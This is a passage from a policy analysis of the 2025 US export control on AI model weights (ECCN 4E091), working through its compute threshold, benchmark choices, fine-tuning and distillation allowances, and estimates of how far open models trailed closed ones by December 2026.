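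The lack of guidance did no harm in practice, because BIS stopped enforcement before companies had to comply and N was probably still below the base threshold. Companies normally classify their own products under the EAR, but Note 2 describes self-classification as relying on official guidance or opinions. Had the rule continued without either, a literal reading of the note would have required exporters to submit a classification request. A bolder company might have estimated N itself, and if it had guessed too high, it would have exported controlled weights without a licence.

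BIS could have removed most of this uncertainty by publishing a value for N on its website, such as 2 × 10^26, with the date it took effect. Developers could then have compared their own count with that figure instead of choosing benchmarks and studying training methods. BIS would have made the difficult judgements once for all developers.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department controlled some advanced models without using a threshold. It sent a letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requiring a licence for any export of its Mythos and Fable models, as described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter relied on other legal powers, although GAO had confirmed a month earlier that 4E091 was still in the regulations. Naming the models avoids the measurement problems in Note 2, but other developers could not tell from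 the letter whether their models would be controlled next. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could later publish a control with technical parameters so that developers would know which thresholds concerned the government.

### Which benchmarks?

The choice of benchmarks can change which open model counts as the most advanced. In a hypothetical example, model A scores 90 percent in mathematics, 80 in programming and 25 in cyberattack tasks, while model B scores 75, 75 and 60. B leads by 70 to 65 on a simple average of all three tests, but A leads by 85 to 75 if cyberattacks are left out. If matching the leader took 1.5 × 10^26 training operations on the three-test average and 2.5 × 10^26 on the two-test average, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would need a licence under the first and be exempt under the second.

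Cyberattack tests are a realistic example, because some models do poorly on them. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall in a British and American study, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models. An aggregate that gave cyberattack tests a fifth of the weight would give Kimi K3 a very different rating from one that ignored them.

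The score rested on little evidence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the AI Safety Institute and was one of the bodies behind the study, said Kimi K3's result came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks on exploiting software flaws, while other models' results drew on more tasks and more kinds of cyber ability. If all 41 tasks count equally, each is worth about 2.4 percentage points.

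Organisations that aggregate benchmark results disagree about how far open models trail closed ones. CAISI evaluated the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on benchmarks from five domains and put it about eight months behind the leading models. The research group Epoch AI uses its own aggregate, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. It had earlier put the average at three months. *Are open models catching up*, an analysis in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, used a different selection of tests and found that open models take half as long to catch up in each new generation. These results do not strictly contradict one another, since CAISI evaluated a single model and Epoch AI averaged over time. But BIS gave developers no way to choose among such aggregates.

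CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek is the closest thing to the technical opinion that BIS had in mind, though CAISI did not issue it under Note 2. Even this evaluation would not have given an exporter N, because it measures the gap in months of delay and points on an index, not in operations. Someone would still have had to estimate how much training could close the gap.

The result also depends on how scores are combined. If one model improves from 90 to 99 percent on an easy test and another improves from 40 to 49 percent on a hard test, a simple average treats the gains as equal. CAISI instead uses a scale on which 400 points is a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. Going from 90 to 99 percent raises the odds elevenfold, from 9:1 to 99:1, which adds about 417 points. Going from 40 to 49 percent multiplies the odds by only 1.44, which adds about 63 points. Both methods are reasonable,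 and BIS's word "aggregate" covers either.

Even on a single benchmark, the measured gap between an open and a closed model can depend on who ran the test. In a discussion under *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, a reader compared results on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. CAISI had measured DeepSeek V4 Pro at 46 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 63 percent, a gap of 17 points. Opus's official score was about 69 percent, and comparing that with CAISI's score for DeepSeek would have given a gap of about 23 points. The reply was that CAISI had run the models under different settings, and that few benchmarks allow a fair comparison.

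Open models can also score too low because of how evaluators run them. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret from a model's developer often use an outside hosting company. *How far behind are open models?* warns that these companies sometimes run models with slight faults that are hard to detect. If that lowered the best open model's score, N would be too low and some closed developers would need licences unnecessarily.

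Benchmarks with public questions have the opposite problem. A developer may train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and its model's score will then overstate its ability. An inflated score for the best open model raises N and removes controls from closed models that are more capable than any published model. BIS's requirement that the benchmarks be "widely used" probably makes this worse, since tests that many people can run tend to have public questions.

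BIS's vagueness about benchmarks had some merit. Once most good models score close to 100 percent on a test, it can no longer separate them, and a fairly cheap model will appear to match the best open one. A list of benchmarks written into the regulation in January 2025 would soon have been out of date, and replacing it would have taken another rule. But BIS could have kept the flexible wording and published a list on its website that it updated every few months.

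### Time to think

A model's score also depends on how much computation it uses while answering, known as test-time compute. Many recent models can work through a problem at length before they reply, or make several attempts and choose the best, which often improves results on difficult questions. Evaluators have to choose a setting. Epoch AI, for instance, lists a score for OpenAI's o3-mini at "high reasoning effort".

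The count of training operations excludes test-time compute, which BIS did not mention in Note 2. Suppose the best open model scores 60 percent when it answers quickly and 75 percent when it uses ten times as much computation on each question. An evaluator might use the 75 percent score and ask how much training a model would need to match it when answering quickly, which could be 4 × 10^26 operations. If the matching model may also use ten times as much computation on each question, 2 × 10^26 might be enough. A closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would be exempt on the first assumption and need a licence on the second.

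It would be fairer to compare models using the same amount of test-time compute, and BIS could have required this in a sentence. It would still have had to choose the amount, because some models gain much more than others from extra thinking. One open model might be the most advanced when answers have to be quick, and another when they can take an hour. Because a well-funded attacker could run a model for that long, concern about weapons is a reason to test with a lot of compute. This would usually favour open models that benefit from long reasoning, and could raise the threshold for closed models.

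## How were fine-tuned and distilled models treated?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let developers build closed models on published weights without a licence, as long as they added only a limited amount of training. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. BIS also required some developers who trained on another model's outputs to count that model's training along with their own.

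### Fine-tuning, distillation and quantization

Developers train a large language model in two stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model gains broad knowledge from a huge and varied collection of data. In post-training, developers refine it for particular uses, for instance by fine-tuning. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can fine-tune it too, as a hospital might do with its own medical notes.

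Much recent post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that earn a reward. For a programming task, the reward might depend on whether the model's code passes a set of tests.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may start from scratch or from published weights. It can learn much of the teacher's skill with far less training than the teacher needed, so the number of operations used to train the student can understate its capability.

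Quantization stores each weight with less precision. If a developer cuts a one-trillion-weight model from 16 bits per weight to four, the file shrinks from two terabytes to half a terabyte, and the model runs on cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of quality. Simple forms of quantization involve no training, so they add nothing to the count of training operations.

### The allowance in Note 1

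Because 4E091 counts all of a model's training, a developer who fine-tunes an open model has to include the operations used to train the original. Without an allowance, a company that downloaded an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and briefly fine-tuned it would have produced controlled weights, even though the original weights were not controlled. BIS wanted to avoid this because users of open models may need to train them further to adapt them for beneficial purposes.

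Note 1 to 4E091 therefore exempts a model derived from published weights unless the additional training exceeds the allowance:

derived-model allowance = the larger of 2.5 × 10^25 and N ÷ 4

In the preamble, BIS gave the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25, but the figure in the regulatory text is 2.5 × 10^25, and the regulatory text prevails. Its figure also makes more sense because it is exactly a quarter of the base threshold of 10^26, so the two parts of the formula meet when N is 10^26. The preamble's figure may be left over from an earlier draft. A developer who relied on it could have applied for a licence unnecessarily after adding 2.2 × 10^25 operations.

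The percentage is also easy to misread. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) described it as 25 percent of the "total" training operations, but under Note 1 it is 25 percent of the operations defined in Note 2, which is N. Suppose N is 2 × 10^26 and a company adds 5.5 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 1.9 × 10^26. The allowance is 5 × 10^25, so the new model is controlled. A company that used a quarter of the new model's total, about 6.1 × 10^25, would have wrongly concluded that it needed no licence. The European Union's rules for modified models use a different measure, one third of the original model's training compute, according to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025).

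None of this arithmetic matters if the developer publishes the derived model, which is then exempt however much training the developer added.

### Worked examples

The table shows how the allowance works together with the base threshold and the exemption in Note 2. All the models are invented, and none of the derived models is published. The figures are in units of 10^25 operations, so the base threshold is 10.

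| N | Published base model | Private training added | Total | Allowance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 2.5 | Not controlled: total is below 10 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.2 | 10.2 | 2.5 | Not controlled: within the allowance |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 2.5 | Controlled |
| 40 | 40 | 9 | 49 | 10 | Not controlled: within the allowance |
| 40 | 40 | 12 | 52 | 10 | Controlled |
| 40 | 8 | 30 | 38 | 10 | Not controlled: total is below N |

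When N is 8 × 10^25, a company that adds 10^25 operations to the best open model doesn't need the allowance, because the total is still under the base threshold. Adding 2.2 × 10^25 puts the total over the base threshold, so the model is free of controls only because of the allowance. Adding 3 × 10^25 exceeds both limits.

If a much better open model then raises N to 4 × 10^26, the allowance grows to 10^26 operations. A company could add as much private training to that open model as the base threshold allows for an entire closed model, and still export the result freely. The allowance therefore rises with the best open model, as the threshold for other closed models does. Like N, the allowance would not fall when training methods improved.

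If a company knows only that N is between 1.4 × 10^26 and 2.8 × 10^26, its allowance could be anywhere from 3.5 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^25.

### When the allowance made a difference

The allowance mattered only for models built on large open models. A derived model needed it only if its total training compute reached the effective threshold, which was 10^26 operations or N, whichever was larger. Because the allowance was a quarter of that threshold, the open base model had to supply at least the other three quarters. While N was at or below 10^26, the base model therefore had to have been trained with at least 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

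Even then, a developer would not always have needed a licence, because License Exception AIA and remote access were still available.

A developer could apparently have renewed its allowance by publishing an intermediate version. Suppose N is below 10^26 and a company wants to add 4 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 8 × 10^25. If it does all the added training privately, the result is controlled. If it publishes the model halfway through, the remaining 2 × 10^25 operations count against a new allowance based on the newly published weights. Nothing in Note 1 rules this out, but the company would be giving competitors half of its added training.

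BIS's security argument for exempting weaker closed models applies only partly to derived models. An attacker has little reason to steal a lightly fine-tuned model, since anyone can download the base and fine-tune it. But the allowance also covered training that few attackers had the computing power to do. On the rough assumption that one advanced chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 2.5 × 10^25 operations take about 17 million chip-hours, or ten weeks on 10,000 chips. A group without that much computing power would have had good reason to steal the finished weights.

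### Counting the teacher's training

If the threshold counted only a model's own training operations, developers could easily get around it. They could train a very large closed model without exporting it, then use its outputs to train a smaller model with fewer than 10^26 operations. Technical Note 3 to 4E091 limits this by adding some of the larger model's operations to the smaller model's count.

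If more than ten percent of a student model's training operations involve unpublished data generated by a single teacher model, the developer must count the operations the teacher used to generate the data. If the teacher's weights are unpublished, the developer must also count the operations used to train the teacher.

For example, consider a student with 500 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the formula in the technical notes, its training takes 6 × 10^25 operations. Now suppose that a fifth of the tokens, four trillion, are unpublished outputs of a closed teacher with one trillion weights, which took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, so producing the data took 8 × 10^24. The student's count is:

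6 × 10^25 + 0.8 × 10^25 + 9 × 10^25 = 1.58 × 10^26

The student is therefore controlled if N is at or below 10^26, even though neither model reached the base threshold alone. If the teacher's weights had been published, the student's count would have been 6.8 × 10^25. It would have been 6 × 10^25, with nothing added for the teacher, if the teacher's outputs had made up only five percent of the training, or if the developer had published the generated data while keeping its weights private.

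BIS also covered student models with several teachers. If multiple closed models together generated the data for more than ten percent of the training, the developer adds only the largest one's training operations to the student's total. Two teachers trained with 9 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 operations would add 9 × 10^25. Because the teachers' shares are combined, the developer cannot avoid the count by using a dozen closed teachers for one percent of the training each.

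No training operation counts twice. In BIS's example, model A helps train models B and C, which then help train model D, and the developer adds A's operations to D's total only once. The example is a little puzzling because, when B and C are both closed, the rule about multiple teachers would normally leave one of them out.

ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication, reported that the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distillation in 2026. Technical Note 3 would not have affected a distilled model whose weights Moonshot had published.

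### Ten percent of which operations?

Technical Note 3 is hard to apply to a student that starts from published weights. The ten percent could be a share of all the operations behind the student, including the open model's original training, or only of those the student's developer added. The text does not specify which.

Suppose N is below 10^26 and a start-up downloads an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. It privately fine-tunes the model with 10^24 operations, using only unpublished answers from a closed chatbot that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. We can ignore the small amount of computation used to generate the answers.

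If the ten percent is measured against all operations, the chatbot's answers account for 10^24 out of 9.1 × 10^25, or 1.1 percent, so Technical Note 3 does not apply and the start-up needs no licence. If it is measured against only the added operations, the answers account for 100 percent, and the start-up must add the chatbot's training. That brings the additional operations to 2.01 × 10^26, about eight times the allowance, and the total to 2.91 × 10^26. The fine-tune then makes the model controlled, although it raised the actual amount of training by about one percent.

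The first interpretation fits the wording better. BIS defined "operations" as those used for pre-training and any subsequent training, and Technical Note 3 refers to ten percent of "the 'operations'" without limiting them to the added ones. This interpretation also fits BIS's aim of sparing people who only lightly fine-tune open models. However, it allows a good deal of distillation. A developer could use up to a ninth of the open model's original operations to train it on a closed model's outputs without exceeding ten percent of the total. For an open model trained with 3.6 × 10^26 operations, that is 4 × 10^25 operations.

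The second interpretation would close this gap, and Note 1 gives it some support by measuring "additional training 'operations'" separately. But the start-up might not have been able to do the calculation, because developers of closed models often keep their training compute secret. BIS could have avoided the problem by saying which total it meant.

### Foreign models modified after training

Under a note to the foreign direct product rule for model weights, a foreign-produced item in 4E091 includes one that someone has "further trained or modified" through fine-tuning, quantization or other techniques.

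In the preamble, BIS explained that later training on other equipment would not remove US jurisdiction. Suppose a company in Singapore trained a closed model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations on controlled American chips while N was below 10^26. It could not have removed the weights from US jurisdiction by fine-tuning them on Chinese chips outside the rule's scope, or by compressing them to a quarter of their size. Without the note, a company might have argued that the modified file was a new product made on uncontrolled equipment.

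The note should not override Note 1, because the preamble discusses only further training of a model already in 4E091. A company in Singapore that quantized an open model would therefore still have had uncontrolled weights. Read on its own, though, the note could seem to cover every fine-tuned foreign model. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025) repeated the wording almost unchanged, describing 4E091 as covering "any foreign-produced item that is further trained or modified".

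### Post-training in 2025 and 2026

The allowance was generous by the standards of many developers, although BIS described the training it meant to spare as "a relatively small amount". *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of what it took to build one developer's language models, reported that reinforcement learning used about 1.4 million chip-hours, or 17 percent of the total compute, not counting data generated offline. At roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, that is about 2 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the minimum allowance. The whole project would have used less than half of the allowance.

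The allowance looks large even compared with the computation used to train some leading closed models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported a statement by Anthropic's chief science officer that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 training operations. That figure includes post-training, as backslashN noted on the LessWrong forum in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), although a reply there suggested that the company's largest models had probably used more. The minimum allowance is thus at least a quarter of the total training computation for most of these models. If their post-training also took about 17 percent of the total, a company could have done as much post-training on an open model without exceeding the allowance.

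But the share of compute spent on post-training has been growing. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested how to divide a fixed amount of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For a very small model of 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as the total budget grew. This is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger, and extra reinforcement learning did little for the study's larger models on one of the main measures. Commercial products offer stronger evidence.

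Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding program, offers customers several coding models called Composer but keeps their weights closed. Cursor said in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that post-training the model used more compute than pre-training its base model. It built the next version, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pre-training on a large collection of data, mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Cursor employee Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the total compute went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training.

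For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026 on the same base, Cursor's share rose to 85 percent, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* gave the same figure from a chart by Cursor, with 7.5 percent for Kimi K2 and another 7.5 percent for the additional training that produced K2.5. These percentages allow a rough estimate in operations. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its weights on each token, and Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, put the original training run at 15.5 trillion tokens. If K2 also used 32 billion weights per token, its pre-training took:

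6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

If that is 7.5 percent of the total, Composer 2.5 took about 4 × 10^25 operations, of which Cursor added about 3.4 × 10^25. The added amount is more than the minimum allowance of 2.5 × 10^25, but 4E091 would not have covered the model because its total was well below 10^26. The same method gives about 1.8 × 10^25 added operations for Composer 2, which would have been within the allowance.

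The estimate depends partly on how one counts reinforcement learning. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* found that generating the model's attempts at tasks took more chip time than updating the weights. BIS counted the operations for "all steps" of training, which most naturally includes generating the attempts. A developer might have argued that this was part of collecting data, which BIS excluded. Technical Note 3 weakens that argument, since it counts the generation of unpublished data once the data account for more than ten percent of the training.

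BIS's allowance suited companies that lightly adapt a large open model, but it would have been too small for developers who applied Cursor's approach to much larger open models. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added between five and six times as much training as its open base had received. A company that did the same with an open model trained with 10^26 operations would add more than 5 × 10^26, while the allowance would be 2.5 × 10^25 if N was also 10^26. Even the threefold addition behind Composer 2 would far exceed a quarter of N.

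One argument for controlling such heavily trained models is that they can be much stronger than their base model in a particular field. Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. If a company put as much training into laboratory biology and kept the weights private, an attacker could not get the same abilities by downloading the base model.

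Relatively few companies would have reached this limit. Lambert (2026) said in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier was rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it requires. Companies with those resources may also stop relying on open models. Cursor said in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, that would be about 4 × 10^26 operations. The derived-model allowance would not apply, so the 2025 rule would have controlled the closed weights unless N was higher than that.

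## Where would the threshold stand today?

If the diffusion rule had stayed in force, the effective threshold in December 2026 would most likely still have been the base threshold of 10^26 training operations. Open models improved greatly after January 2025, but largely because their developers got more capability from each operation. Matching the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, therefore probably takes fewer than 10^26 operations. On general benchmarks, Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the leading closed models by about three months.

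### The leading open models and their training

When BIS wrote the rule, the open model with the most training behind it was probably Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had published in July 2024. It uses all of its 405 billion weights on every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. BIS's formula gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is a little over a third of the base threshold, which supports BIS's statement that no open model had passed it.

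DeepSeek published R1 a week after BIS issued the rule. Epoch AI estimates that R1's May 2025 update took 4.0 × 10^24 operations to train, about a tenth of Llama's total. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it has many sub-networks and uses only a few of them on each token. The leading open models since then have had the same design.

The figures from R1 to Kimi K2.5 in this table are Epoch AI's estimates. Those for the last two models are rough calculations, explained below.

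| Model | Developer | Weights published | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 (May 2025 version) |
| Qwen3-235B, updated | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 1 to 4 × 10^25, pre-training only |
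| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 1 to 25 × 10^25 |

From R1 to Kimi K2.5, each model in the table scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the one before, and the score rose from 142 to 148. Training compute grew by less than 50% over the same period.

Kimi K3 was a much larger model, with 2.8 trillion weights. It uses 104 billion of them on each token, more than three times as many as K2 does. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argued that open developers had made fast progress on reinforcement learning and long reasoning but had barely increased the size of their models, and that they would fall further behind the best closed models if this continued.

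K3.1 Pro appears to be K3 with more post-training. Maier (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two share a base and that the new model received substantially more reinforcement learning. Moonshot opened API access on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. During those 12 days the model was not "published" as the EAR uses the term, so it could not have affected N.

### Has any open model passed 10^26?

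No open model is known to have passed 10^26 operations in training. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2*, 2025). Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many, to reach 10^26 operations in pre-training alone. DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in April 2026, uses 49 billion weights per token and would have needed about 340 trillion tokens.

Post-training compute also counts toward the threshold, so K3.1 Pro is the most likely of these models to have exceeded it. Moonshot announced the model with a launch post rather than a technical report, so outsiders can only guess how much reinforcement learning it received.

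The answer also depends on counting only the weights a model uses on each token, which is the natural reading of BIS's definition. Counting all 2.8 trillion of K3's weights would give 2.6 × 10^26 operations, even assuming K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens. By that method, the open model Kimi K2.5 had already passed 10^26 by January 2026. It has about a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them on each token, so counting them all would raise Epoch AI's estimate from 5.8 × 10^24 to about 1.8 × 10^26.

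A possible exception is Grok 3, a closed model that xAI released in February 2025 and probably trained with several times 10^26 operations. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, said that August that the company would publish the weights in about six months. If it did, Grok 3 was probably the first open model past the base threshold, although the timeline of key open models in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) runs to August 2026 and does not include it. Publication on that schedule would hardly have affected N, which depends on the most advanced open model. By early 2026, Kimi K2.5 already scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than Grok 3's successor, Grok 4.

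### How far open models trail closed ones

BIS's other factual premise was that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that a 2024 Epoch AI study found a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Most later estimates of the overall gap have been shorter than the low end of that range.

The average lag of three months in October 2025 corresponded to a gap of about 7 points on Epoch AI's later index, and the average of four months since January 2026 corresponded to 8 points. The gap changes with each release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at 5 points on 1 September 2026.

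*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent overall estimate, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. It measures each open model's lag at release as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. This lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's score was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

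Mozilla estimated the lag differently, using data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. It found that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so at any moment they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. Mozilla put the doubling time for open models at 3.9 months. Open models would catch up if both trends continued, but the trends are short and the field is changing fast, so they are a weak basis for a forecast.

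In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an estimate from October 2026 that open models trail by six to seven months. The best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's own tests, in which GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research, using 291 tasks, estimated the lag at 5.7 months.

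CAISI similarly judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open model when it came out in June 2026, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. That fits CAISI's other results, which put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall and Kimi K3 far behind on a single test of exploiting software flaws.

### Why the estimates differ

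Much of the disagreement comes from what the tests cover. A developer can also deliberately make a model weaker in some areas than others. According to Maier, Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) and reduced it before releasing the weights. The best open model overall may therefore be well behind in hacking, where GLM-5.3 leads the open models.

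Even within cybersecurity, one test can produce a very different result from an average of several. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But it trailed both on a harder test that involved developing exploits, so someone who relied on CyberGym alone would have missed the gap.

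The measured lag also depends on whether the benchmark questions are public. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of eight to ten months on the private ones and four to six on the public ones. Developers may have trained on public questions, or worked hardest on the skills that well-known tests measure. Either would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are on unfamiliar work.

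Two indexes from the same company can also disagree. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. On the company's long-run index, which Raschka used, K3.1 Pro was level with Fable 5.1, which puts it two months behind.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. It is shortest on the day an open model comes out and then grows by a day every day until a better one appears, which is how K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 without changing. An average over several months will therefore be longer than a lag measured on release days. All of these methods also count from the day a closed model becomes public. Raschka pointed out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

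The evidence supports BIS's premise that open models are weaker than closed ones, but the gap is modest. Closed models lead by about two to four months on broad public benchmarks, and by between four and ten months in cybersecurity and on private tests.

### An estimate of N for December 2026

If Moonshot's licence leaves the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro published, the natural starting point for estimating N is the compute used to train it. That figure should be a fair first guess at what others would need, since Moonshot described many of K3's methods in a public report.

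The operation count depends on three inputs. The number of weights used per token is 104 billion, if K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3. The number of training tokens is uncertain, so the table uses the 15.5 trillion Moonshot used for K2, about twice that, and about four times that. The amount of post-training is even more uncertain. The low case adds a fifth of the pre-training total, the middle case adds an amount equal to the pre-training total, and the high case makes post-training 85 percent of the whole, the same share as Cursor's own training in Composer 2.5. The results are in units of 10^25 operations, so the base threshold is 10.

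| Training tokens | Pre-training | With low post-training | With middle post-training | With high post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| 30 trillion | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 12.5 |
| 60 trillion | 3.8 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 25 |

Only two of the totals exceed the base threshold, and both are based on the high case for post-training. With 30 trillion tokens, that case implies about 1.06 × 10^26 operations of post-training, or 74 million chip-hours at 4 × 10^14 operations per second. If Moonshot had done it all in the 14 weeks between the launches of K3 and K3.1 Pro, it would have needed about 31,000 advanced chips running continuously. That seems unlikely, because Moonshot was so short of computing power in July that it stopped taking new subscribers. However, some of the post-training would have been done earlier, for K3 itself.

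N could differ from Moonshot's own count in either direction. It would be higher if Moonshot relied on methods it has not published. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. Moonshot reported that K3's methods were about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. If its unpublished methods provide a gain that large, the middle estimate rises from 3.8 × 10^25 to 9.4 × 10^25, just short of the base threshold. N would also be higher if K3 learned from the outputs of closed models, as the White House has alleged, and a matching model had to be trained without them.

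N would be lower if another developer had published more efficient methods since K3 came out. It could also be lower if cybersecurity made up much of the aggregate, because GLM-5.3 might then count as the most advanced open model. Its base has only 700 billion weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

A reasonable range for N is therefore 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26, with the most likely values between about 4 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25. Combining the highest figure in the table with the factor of 2.5 for secret methods would give 6 × 10^26, but every uncertain assumption would have to be wrong in the same direction. The rule that N cannot fall makes no difference here, because earlier open models probably never raised it above 10^26 either. Across most of the range, the effective threshold stays at 10^26.

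### Which closed models would have needed a licence

At a threshold of 10^26, 4E091 would not have covered many of the best closed models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, but labels the figure speculative. If it is right, OpenAI could have sent the weights abroad without a licence in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index and the updated Qwen3-235B scored 146. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would not have needed a licence either, since Anthropic says they took less than 10^26 operations.

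The rule would have controlled closed models with very large training runs. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations. The rule might also have controlled Anthropic's largest models.

If N were at the top of the range, 2.5 × 10^26, closed models between the base threshold and that figure would also have been uncontrolled, but Grok 4 would still have been controlled. The derived-model allowance would have grown from 2.5 × 10^25 to about 6 × 10^25, enough to cover the training Cursor added to Composer 2.5.

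The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 required licences for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. If Anthropic trained those models with less than 10^26 operations, 4E091 would not have covered them, even though the government considered them dangerous enough to control by name.

### When capability spreads but the threshold stays put

Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 show how an efficient open model could defeat the purpose of the moving threshold. In January 2026, a year after the rule, K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index and Grok 4 scored 147.4. Training K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, and training Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26, about 86 times as many. Anyone could download K2.5, which was roughly as capable as Grok 4, so by BIS's own reasoning an attacker had little incentive to steal Grok 4's weights. Yet those weights would have stayed under control, because K2.5's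 training compute was only around six percent of the base threshold, too little to raise it.

The comparison has weaknesses. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap almost completely, and the estimate of Grok 4's training compute could be far off. But even if that estimate were ten times too high, K2.5 would have used only about a ninth as much compute. More seriously, two models with equal overall scores may differ in the abilities that worried BIS, as the cybersecurity results suggest.

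N does not rise in such cases because each new open model is measured against the methods published by the time it appears. If open developers double training efficiency and publish their methods, they can release a much better model without increasing the amount of training others need to match it. BIS's sentence about algorithmic improvements only stops N from falling once a model has set it, and does not raise it.

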